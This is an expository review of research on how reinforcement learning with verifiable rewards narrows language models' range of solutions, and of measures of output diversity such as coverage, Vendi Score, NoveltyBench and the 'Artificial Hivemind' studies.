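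Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to the small groups of answers from which models learn. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws perhaps eight answers to a problem and gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. It then changes the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing about that problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving it will draw eight wrong answers 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters, and the rare solution may become rarer still before it earns a reward.

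Zhou tested this on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, using the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH. GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%. The drop is about as large as the standard deviation across the three training runs (0.7 points), so it is weak evidence that the trained model falls behind the base model at large $k$. On MATH500, the trained model stayed ahead of it at every $k$ up to 256.

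The losses were far larger on problems that the base model solved in under 10% of attempts but had a fair chance of solving within 256. Pass@256 fell by 39 points on these problems, as the explanation predicts. The size of this effect is uncertain because Zhou counts an average of 654 problems in this group that the base model solved and the trained model did not, but elsewhere gives only 201 across all difficulties.

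Results from an altered training method further support the explanation. On problems that the base model failed eight times in a row, the new method kept the model close to its original behaviour instead of applying GRPO. Pass@256 then rose to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%.

In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect the narrowing with a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. To counter this, they had the model continue a smaller model's partial solution in about a fifth of its training cases. They report that the advantage over ordinary RLVR grew with $k$, which they tested up to 128. This fits Zhou's account well enough, since a model made to start from an unfamiliar point may find a solution it would otherwise rarely have sampled.

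To find out what the gain at $k = 1$ consists of, Yang compared 20 published models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the base reasoning models from which developers had trained them, drawing eight answers to each physics or mathematics problem. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the base models often ran out of room, about 82% of the change came from how often a model finished its answer. With enough tokens, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often on problems the base model could sometimes solve. Problems that the base model got wrong all eight times added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets, after subtracting the reverse cases.

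The subtraction is necessary because chance alone produces many apparent discoveries. Suppose two identical models each have a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try. The first fails all eight tries with probability 0.43, and the second succeeds at least once with probability 0.57, so the second will seem to have solved something new about a quarter of the time. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes were confirmed when he sampled again or read the answers. But eight tries are too few to settle the dispute at large $k$. If training raised the chance of solving a problem from zero to 2%, the trained model would still fail all eight tries 85% of the time.

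### Evidence that training can add solutions

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's sample includes a later version, ProRL v2. At the 8,000-token limit used in its training, its entire gain in pass@1 on physics came from finishing more answers. On problems that both the base and trained models finished, ProRL v2 and the three other models whose base models often ran out of tokens had also become somewhat more reliable. These results cast some doubt on the claim about prolonged training, but they don't refute it because Yang tested at $k = 8$.

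Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of new solutions in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 10 problems that the model rarely solved and 10 that it had not solved at all. The researchers trained the model on these solutions, applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty, and went through the cycle three times.

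The curriculum training experiments used five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model's failures separately, the base models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts per problem. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these, but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

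The written solutions came from outside the model, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' claim about a model that learns only from its own answers. The results for ordinary RLVR bear more directly on that claim, and they varied widely. RLVR raised pass@256 in seven of the fifteen model-test pairings, lowered it in six and left two unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, but the losses at $k = 256$ are not universal.

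*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to all of a model's parameters, tests the altered copies, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored best. The researchers trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested each on six tasks with up to 32 attempts. After GRPO, models scored below their base versions at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The evolution strategy raised average pass@32 for all three models, but by only 0.7, 1.8 and 0.1 points. It also lowered average pass@1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 60.1% to 59.6%.

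The result was milder for a fourth model, which was trained on harder problems and tested on mathematics competitions. GRPO raised its average pass@32 from 77.4% to 78.0%, and the evolution strategy raised it to 78.9%. The choice of training algorithm seems to matter, though 32 attempts are far fewer than the hundreds at which Yue and colleagues reported reversals.

### Correct answers by luck

One of the six tasks was GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a pass@1 of 21.4% and a pass@32 of 94.4%. Random guessing would give a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@32 of 99.99%, so the model's high pass@32 is no evidence that it can do the science.

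On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, pass@k may fall only because the model has stopped varying its guesses. The evolution strategy raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's pass@32 on GPQA from 90.4% to 95.5%, which accounts for nearly half of that model's average gain over the six tasks. Without GPQA and CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple choice, GRPO still left the trained model below its base in 10 of 12 comparisons, so guessing doesn't explain the whole pattern that Ba and colleagues found.

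Luck is less of a problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but it still matters when a model gets many attempts. Uniform random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Language models don't guess uniformly, so these figures are only a rough guide to the risk. To guard against lucky guesses, a tester can check the working behind a rare success or choose a task in which the answer has to contain the solution.

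### Counting every solution

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, chose such a task. In Countdown, the solver receives three or four numbers and a target, and has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is $4 \times 7 + 5 - 9$ and another is $4 \times 9 - 5 - 7$. A program can list every solution, treating mere reorderings as the same, and the researchers checked the lists against a second, independently written program. They could then measure coverage exactly:

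$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{distinct valid solutions found in the samples}}{\text{all valid solutions to the problem}}.$$

Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved whether the samples contain one solution or ten. Coverage differs between these cases, so it can fall even while a model keeps solving the same problems.

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved the model every 25 steps. They also tested saved versions of a similar model that someone else had trained with GRPO and published. They drew 320 answers to each of 150 problems for the first model and 135 for the second.

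| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.633 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.268 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285 while coverage fell from 0.337 to 0.111. The rise in accuracy is about 5.6-fold. Zhou and Li describe it as more than fiftyfold over these steps, which would be consistent with measuring from step 25 instead of step 50.

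The choice of starting point also matters for coverage, because the final value of 0.111 is slightly above the untrained model's 0.097. Fewer than 3% of the untrained model's outputs were in a valid format, so its coverage is weak evidence of the range of solutions it might have found. At 256 attempts, the fully trained model solved 38.5% of the problems and the untrained one 22.8%. The run therefore doesn't reproduce the reversal that Yue and colleagues reported between base and trained models, but it does show that the model lost breadth after it had learned the format.

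Coverage fell even on the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, from 0.564 to 0.286. The model solved another 33 problems only at step 50, and at step 275 it failed all of them even with 2,048 attempts at each. However, none of its step 275 answers to these 33 problems was in a readable format, so the failures don't establish that it could no longer solve them.

### Openings the model no longer tries

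A solution can disappear because the model no longer starts on it, or because it starts and then makes a mistake. To separate these, Zhou and Li grouped solutions into families according to the first number and operation. The two solutions to the 24 problem above both belong to the family that begins "4 ×". The chance of solving a problem through family $b$ is then

$$P(\text{solve through } b) = P(\text{begin with } b)\times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid \text{begin with } b).$$

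In the most direct test, the model continued from a supplied opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, it completed a solution in the chosen family in 1.8% of attempts without an opening and 21.2% with one. Adding the result of the first calculation raised this only a little further, to 27.6%.

Chance alone would produce part of the improvement. Once the opening is fixed, about 7.0% of possible continuations reach the target, so the model did about three times as well as random arithmetic. The success rate without an opening may also be artificially low. In that condition, the model found a valid solution of any family in only 6.0% of attempts, compared with 28.5% in its usual format, which suggests that the unfamiliar prompt hurt its performance. The twelvefold increase therefore probably overstates the opening's contribution.

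Comparisons over time avoid some of this difficulty, because the prompt stays the same. Given the same openings in the same format, the model completed the chosen family more often at step 275 than at step 50, by 10.7 percentage points, even though the range of openings it produced on its own had narrowed. Zhou and Li also identified 28 families that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, it completed them 47.5% of the time at step 50 and 52.9% at step 275. The difference is well within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the model had lost the ability to carry out these solutions.

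The researchers got a similar result by measuring the probability the model assigned to 1,530 ready-made solutions. Between steps 25 and 275, the probability of a typical token in the opening, before the first operator, fell by a factor of about 90, compared with 1.3 for later tokens. The contrast is smaller for whole solutions because the later part has more tokens, but the opening still accounts for about three quarters of the total change in log probability. The change per token was also much larger in the opening in the GRPO run, where supplying an opening raised the completion rate from 10.4% to 18.8%.

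Supplying an opening works better in some cases than in others. On a separate set of problems, the researchers supplied openings for 276 families that the late model never used, including many that it may never have used much at any stage. The model completed only 8.7% of these attempts. For the 33 lost problems, they placed an opening after one of the model's own failed attempts, and it then completed the chosen family 17.6% of the time. Prompting it to continue without an opening produced some valid solution 11.7% of the time, so some of those problems had evidently been lost because of formatting or because the model stopped too soon.

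The evidence suggests that training made the PPO model better at completing arithmetic and less likely to begin answers in certain ways, and that the second change accounts for much of the lost coverage. The PPO settings were unusual, with only one answer per problem in each update and no penalty for moving away from the original model, but the GRPO run shows the same pattern with different settings.

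Other forms of training don't narrow the model as much. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on worked examples with several solutions to each problem. Its coverage was 0.709 and its pass@1 was 0.333, while the late GRPO model had a coverage of 0.268 and a pass@1 of 0.429. Coverage was 0.471 with one example solution per problem and 0.766 with eight.

Narrowing also doesn't always reduce pass@k. On six mathematics benchmarks, RLVR cut the proportion of distinct calculation sequences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers from 0.780 to 0.444, but pass@64 hardly changed, from 0.754 to 0.760. The open model OLMo-3 7B was trained on worked examples and on preferences between answers before RLVR. During RLVR, its pass@64 rose from 0.784 to 0.828 while the variety of its calculations stayed about the same. A tester who wants to know whether a model has lost alternative solutions therefore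 has to count the distinct solutions as well as the problems solved.

### Unseen solutions and unseen attempts

A solution that never appears in the samples may still have a nonzero probability. After 512 misses, any probability up to 0.0058 remains plausible by the usual 5% standard. At that upper limit, another 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of finding the solution. Zhou and Li drew 1,024 answers per problem and split them into two halves. Of the 337 families missing from the first half, 336 were also missing from the second, so most of them were very rare, though not necessarily impossible.

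Sampling settings can also exclude a solution to which the network still assigns some probability. Zhou and Li used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. An opening outside that set can't appear, however many answers the tester draws. When they kept all the tokens and changed nothing else, the late PPO model's coverage rose from 0.108 to 0.138. A much higher temperature and a different rule for discarding tokens raised coverage to 0.194 but reduced pass@1 to 0.238. No setting they tried restored coverage to 0.337, its value at step 50, so the narrowing comes partly from the network and partly from how the tester samples from it.

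Even when measured exactly, coverage describes a collection of separate attempts, not how widely the model searched within each one. If 320 samples contain eight different solutions, the model may have considered only one solution each time and happened to start in different places. Another model could try twenty combinations in every reasoning trace but always settle on the same one, so its coverage would be low despite a broad search.

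The GRPO run may show this difference. During training, the entropy of the opening fell from 1.585 to 0.760 in the final answers and from 2.225 to 0.081 in the reasoning traces. Late in training, the model therefore began its working in almost the same way every time, yet its final answers still varied. One explanation is that it usually tried the same opening first and then moved on to others within the same attempt. The entropy figures can't confirm this without a record of the combinations each trace tried and rejected.

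## How output diversity is measured

Zhou and Li could calculate exact coverage because a program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle. Nobody can list every good metaphor for time, so for open-ended prompts like this, researchers instead measure output diversity, meaning how much a system's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. There are several ways to measure it, and they can give different results for which of two sets of answers is more diverse.

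### Ten metaphors for time

Suppose a model answers "Write a metaphor about time" ten times. Eight answers compare time to a river, one to a weaver and one to a train.

One measure counts distinct word sequences:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences in the answers}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences in the answers}}.$$

If all ten answers have the form "Time is a river", they contain 30 two-word sequences, of which only five are different ("time is", "is a", "a river", "a weaver" and "a train"), so distinct-2 is 0.17. Changing one answer to "Time flows like a river" would raise distinct-2 without adding a new image. The ratio also falls as the sample grows, because the same phrases repeat. Twenty answers with the same proportions of each image would have a distinct-2 of 0.08.

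Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) avoided this ratio in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* because they had 50 answers from each model but only about three from people. Instead, they compared answers in pairs, dividing the number of four-character sequences found in both answers by the number found in either.

Another approach is to sort the answers by meaning and count the types, which gives three here. It would also give three if the answers were split four, three and three. The effective number takes the shares into account:

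$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of type $i$ and the expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy. If all the types are equally common, the effective number is simply the number of types. For the ten metaphors it is

$$\exp(-0.8\ln 0.8 - 2 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) = e^{0.639} \approx 1.9.$$

A set with an effective number near two can still consist mostly of one type. For example, a set of seven rivers and three weavers has an effective number of 1.8, so it helps to report the share of the most common type as well. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a type, since an ocean and a tide could be counted as two images or one.

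Embeddings avoid that decision. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For $n$ answers with embeddings $\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_n$, the mean pairwise distance is

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left[1-\cos(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j)\right].$$

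Rao's quadratic entropy is almost the same quantity, except that it also counts each answer's zero distance from itself:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[1-\cos(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j)\right] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar d.$$

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score combines similarity with the idea of an effective number. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers, divided by $n$. The eigenvalues of this table, $\lambda_i$, add up to 1 and describe how the answers are spread over independent directions. The score is

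$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

The Vendi Score equals the effective number of types if answers of the same type have a similarity of 1 and answers of different types have a similarity of 0. The score is lower when the types partly resemble one another.

The measures give different results for three invented sets of ten answers. The similarity is 1 for identical answers, 0.9 for reworded versions of the same image, and 0.7 for different images.

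| | 8 identical rivers, 1 weaver, 1 train | 8 reworded rivers, 1 weaver, 1 train | 5 identical rivers, 5 identical weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Effective number | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Vendi Score | 1.45 | 2.07 | 1.53 |

Rewording the rivers raises all three embedding measures, even though the images are the same. The rewording also puts the second set ahead of the third, while the effective number ranks the third ahead of the second. A mean distance of about 0.17 could therefore come from two common images or from one image in many wordings. The Vendi Score has the same weakness because it depends entirely on the similarities.

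### Counting answers that a user would find different

*NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts the distinct types of answer a model gives. Two answers are of the same type if a user who has seen one would not benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of answers themselves and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100, it agreed with their judgement 79% of the time (an appendix gives 71%). A program then compares each new answer with a random member of each existing class, and starts a new class if the classifier finds no match. If $c_i$ is the class of answer $i$, the score for $k$ answers is the number of different classes:

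$$\text{distinct}_k = \left|\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}\right|.$$

Classifier errors could distort this count considerably. If each comparison of two different answers had an independent 20% chance of a false match, the classifier would sort ten distinct answers into only about 5.5 classes on average. One model averaged 6.74 classes, so the false match rate is probably below 20%.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle", "List a capital city in Africa" and "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, at a temperature of 1.

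| Model | Classes in ten answers | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but had a low utility, a second score that includes quality. A separate model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and an answer that repeats an earlier class gets zero. The score assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability $p = 0.8$, so later answers count for less:

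$$\text{utility} = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\,n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the rating of answer $i$, and $n_i$ is 1 if its class is new and 0 otherwise. If all ten metaphors for time were rated 10, the set would score 5.5 with the weaver and the train in second and third place, but 3.5 with them in fifth and ninth. Utility helps in judging a product, but it doesn't measure diversity alone.

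Eight of the researchers answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and their answers varied more than those of the three models tested in the same way. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. This compares a group of people with one model sampled repeatedly, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a single person would probably also name the same car each time.

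Paraphrasing the prompt or telling the model to give unique answers increased variety only a little. When the earlier answers were kept in the conversation and each new prompt asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the people in variety. The models could therefore produce other answers, but rarely did so when each request was independent.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked whether different models also give similar answers. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations and chose 100 for their main tests. They sampled 50 answers to each request from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar the answers were.

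In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average pairwise similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Different models sometimes used the same wording. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

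In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues took 1,250 answers to the prompt about time from 25 models and plotted them in two dimensions. The answers formed two clusters, a large one for "time is a river" and a smaller one for "time is a weaver". They called the overall pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that people who keep reading similar answers may come to think more alike.

### One dominant image and a tail

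In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They gave the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" to 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected 50 answers from each. They did the same for 11 other topics, such as love, food and the Internet. Jiang and colleagues also shared the answers of 43 of their models.

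A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the variation between embeddings. For the 12 topics, the two plotted dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of it, and capturing 90% took 60 to 110 dimensions. Automatic clustering of the full embeddings found more than two clusters for every topic, but one method found 4 to 23 and another found 22 to 41. On samples of the original data the same size as the new data, two of the three methods found three clusters or fewer. The number of clusters evidently depends heavily on the method, so it is weak evidence about the number of ideas.

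Reading the answers provides better evidence. A language model, Claude Fable 5, labelled what each of the 750 new answers compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5% of them, "sculptor" in 18.4%, "pickpocket" in 16.4% and "weaver" in 13.6%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because an answer can contain several images. A second copy of the model saw only the text of 100 of these answers and picked a main image for each. Its choice was always among the original labels. This agreement is good, but two copies of the same model may share the same mistakes.

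The effective number of images was 6.23, which overstates how varied the answers usually were, because three of the 15 models usually offered a menu of metaphors and two others did so occasionally. Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in these menus. Among the 617 answers that gave just one metaphor, "river" accounted for 85.1% and the effective number was 1.86, close to the 1.9 of the invented set of ten. The original data show the same pattern, with "river" in 90.2% of the answers from the 43 models and weaving in 3.3%.

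The answers form one dominant image with a tail of rarer ones, so describing them as two clusters is wrong. The dominant image accounts for 85% of the answers, which makes them more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. The rarer images already appear in response to the ordinary prompt, so developers might be able to bring out more of them by changing the prompt, without retraining the models.

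Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, because it was the least diverse of the 12 topics when measured by Rao's quadratic entropy within each model. The labels gave a similar result. The most common idea made up 68% of a sample of answers about time and 23% of those about nature, and the effective number of ideas was 1.6 for time and 4.9 for nature.

By effective rank, though, time was the second most diverse topic within models. Effective rank applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance, which describe how the answers vary around their average. It measures how many directions the answers vary in, regardless of how far they vary. Time ranked high because the many answers about rivers differed from one another in many directions, even though the differences were small.

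Rao's quadratic entropy can also show how much of the diversity lies between models. If every model contributes the same number of answers, then

$$Q_{\text{pooled}} = Q_{\text{within}} + Q_{\text{between}}.$$

For time, the pooled value was 0.301 and the average within a model was 0.144, leaving 0.157 for differences between models. By this measure, someone who consults several models sees about twice as much variation as someone who keeps asking one. Some of the extra variation may be in style and length rather than ideas.

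### Which answers to compare with

Any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, unlike a description of an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen with twice as much oxygen in the air. Jiang and colleagues' similarity threshold of 0.8 looks high because they compare it with pairs of answers to different prompts, which mostly have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

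Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. They found these pairs in the original data by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15 prompts.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
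| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas were above the threshold. Similarity is also a mediocre guide to whether two answers share an idea. When one pair shared an idea and another didn't, the pair that did had the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

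Some of the effect remained. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8 even with min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety, which is roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The two figures are not closely matched, because the first is for answers from the same model and the second is for answers from a pool of 43 models. The gap also does not show that models are more alike than people. Two people sometimes have the same idea, and the comparison set excludes all such pairs, so a group of human writers could exceed its rate too. However, the comparison answers all come from models, and any style they share may have raised the baseline.

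A claim that answers are too similar needs a comparison distribution, the range of results expected from a suitable reference group. For a fair die, this distribution is known exactly. Zhang and colleagues print five GPT-4o rolls of a 20-sided die: 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five rolls of a fair 20-sided die fall within a span of five numbers only about 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues may have picked a striking example, but anyone can check the claim with more rolls from GPT-4o.

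No such calculation is possible for metaphors, because the river is one of the oldest human images for time. If 80% of people would also choose it, the models' river share of 80.5% reproduces human habits, but if only 20% would, the models have narrowed the range a great deal. Nobody has collected matched human answers to the Hivemind prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with online workers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

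Davey and colleagues took 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers in an older dataset, and sampled 50 answers from each of 23 open-weight models. Answers from two different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.857 for two answers from the same model. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

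Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and gives a gap of 0.093. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and the effect of length was tested only for answers from the same model. In that test, which used a second embedding model, cutting all answers to 500 characters reduced the gap only from 0.143 to 0.134. These results are reasonable evidence that these models are less varied than people on these prompts, but they don't establish how people would answer the Hivemind prompts.

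Jiang and colleagues also counted how many of their 25 models were represented among the 50 most similar answers to a prompt. The average was about eight, which they took as a sign that the models are hard to tell apart. Fifty answers drawn at random from all 1,250 would include about 22 models, whereas if each model's answers formed a separate group, all 50 would come from one model. It isn't clear whether eight is high, because nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

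### What a different prompt changes

The version of the Hivemind paper that Schaeffer and colleagues quote concludes that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Another version treats training as one part of a broader approach and states that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. The stronger conclusion rested on the failure of min-p sampling, but that failure is poor evidence about other methods that leave the model unchanged.

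Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised the average effective rank, and the poet prompt raised it from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled answers. That prompt also produced the shortest answers, so extra length doesn't explain the increase.

The effect on ideas was smaller. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the two strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The share of answers the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. These may include original ideas that fit no category or answers that make little sense, and the researchers did not measure quality.

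### Diversity and capability

More capable models tend to give less varied answers. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) compared models' diversity scores with their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The correlation was −0.59 for the Hivemind measure (average embedding distance between a model's answers) and −0.32 for NoveltyBench. Squaring these figures shows that accuracy accounts for about 35% of the variation between models in Hivemind scores and 10% in NoveltyBench scores. The NoveltyBench correlation may be weaker because it uses utility, a score that reflects both variety and quality, so a capable model can lose points for repetition but gain them for better answers.

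A correlation across models between MMLU-Pro scores and output variety doesn't show what causes it. Larger models usually go through more training of several kinds, and any of these could reduce variety without causing the higher MMLU-Pro scores. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the 405-billion-parameter Llama model gave more varied answers than the 70-billion-parameter one.

Some of the diversity in weak models' answers also comes from failure. Davey and colleagues found that the smallest models produced incoherent strings of characters in some languages, which made their answers less similar. But when they excluded cases where a model often answered in the wrong language, a model's ability in a language still predicted how much more alike its answers were than people's.

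Comparing the same model before and after training comes closer to identifying a cause. Schapiro and colleagues did this for five models with the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4, but the average number of different words a model used over 40 attempts fell from 296 to 97. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the models tested, yet it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. A model can therefore produce lists of very different words that hardly change between attempts. The task's scores did not significantly predict either of the two measures of output diversity.

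The fall in coverage that Zhou and Li found during reinforcement learning also happened within one model. Neither result shows that a more capable model must produce less varied outputs, because a different kind of training might raise ability without reducing variety.

### Two systems that diversity ranks the wrong way round

The variety of a model's answers doesn't show how many possibilities it considered. Suppose system A considers a thousand metaphors for time and reports the one it judges best, which is the same one every time. System B picks one of the thousand at random and reports it without considering any other. System B's answers will vary more, even though it considers fewer possibilities.

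In ten runs, system A gives the same answer every time, so its effective number and Vendi Score are 1 and its mean pairwise distance is 0. System B gives 9.96 different answers on average and scores far higher on all three measures. But A considers a thousand candidates per answer and B considers only one, so using output diversity to measure breadth of search would rank the two systems in the wrong order.

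The opposite rule, that less diversity means a broader search, would also fail. System C considers the same thousand metaphors and reports one of the ten best at random, while system D always gives the same stored answer without searching.

| System | Candidates considered per answer | Different answers expected in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| A: reports the best | 1,000 | 1 |
| B: reports a random one | 1 | 9.96 |
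| C: reports one of the ten best | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| D: reports a stored answer | 1 | 1 |

All four combinations are possible because diversity depends only on the probabilities of the final answers, and a system discards most of its candidates before it answers. If D's stored answer is also A's best, D and A give the same outputs for the same inputs, so no measure of their outputs can distinguish them.

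B produces ten metaphors over ten runs but never compares them, so this is repeated sampling without a search. If a person reads the ten answers and keeps the best, the person and B together have searched among ten candidates. The diversity of B's answers is then useful because it gives the person more to choose from.

The negative correlation between diversity and capability is therefore consistent with two explanations. Capable models might consider many answers and consistently settle on the same one, like A, or they might go straight to a familiar answer, like D. Models do give other answers when asked, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model may come up with an alternative only after the request.

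The lists of metaphors are more informative about breadth than ten separate answers, because each list contains several candidates from one attempt. They also preserve the order of the ideas, which shows whether the model kept to one theme or moved between several.

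## What the order of ideas shows about search

For decades, psychologists have studied the order in which people list ideas, mostly with two tasks. In the Alternate Uses Task, which J. P. Guilford described in 1967, people list as many creative uses as they can for an everyday object such as a brick. In animal naming, also called a semantic or verbal fluency task, they name as many animals as they can in a few minutes.

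### Persistent and flexible routes

When people list uses for an object, they tend to follow one of two routes, though most lists mix the two. *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (Nath, Dayan and Stevenson, 2024) illustrates them with a brick. On the persistent route, a person gives many ideas from a few categories, such as breaking a window, breaking a lock and cracking nuts. On the flexible route, they change category often, for example by suggesting building a doll's house, then lifting the brick for exercise, then using it as a coaster. Earlier studies found that either route can lead to creative ideas.

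Researchers often call the persistent route deep search and the flexible route broad search. A list of ideas leaves out any that its author considered and rejected.

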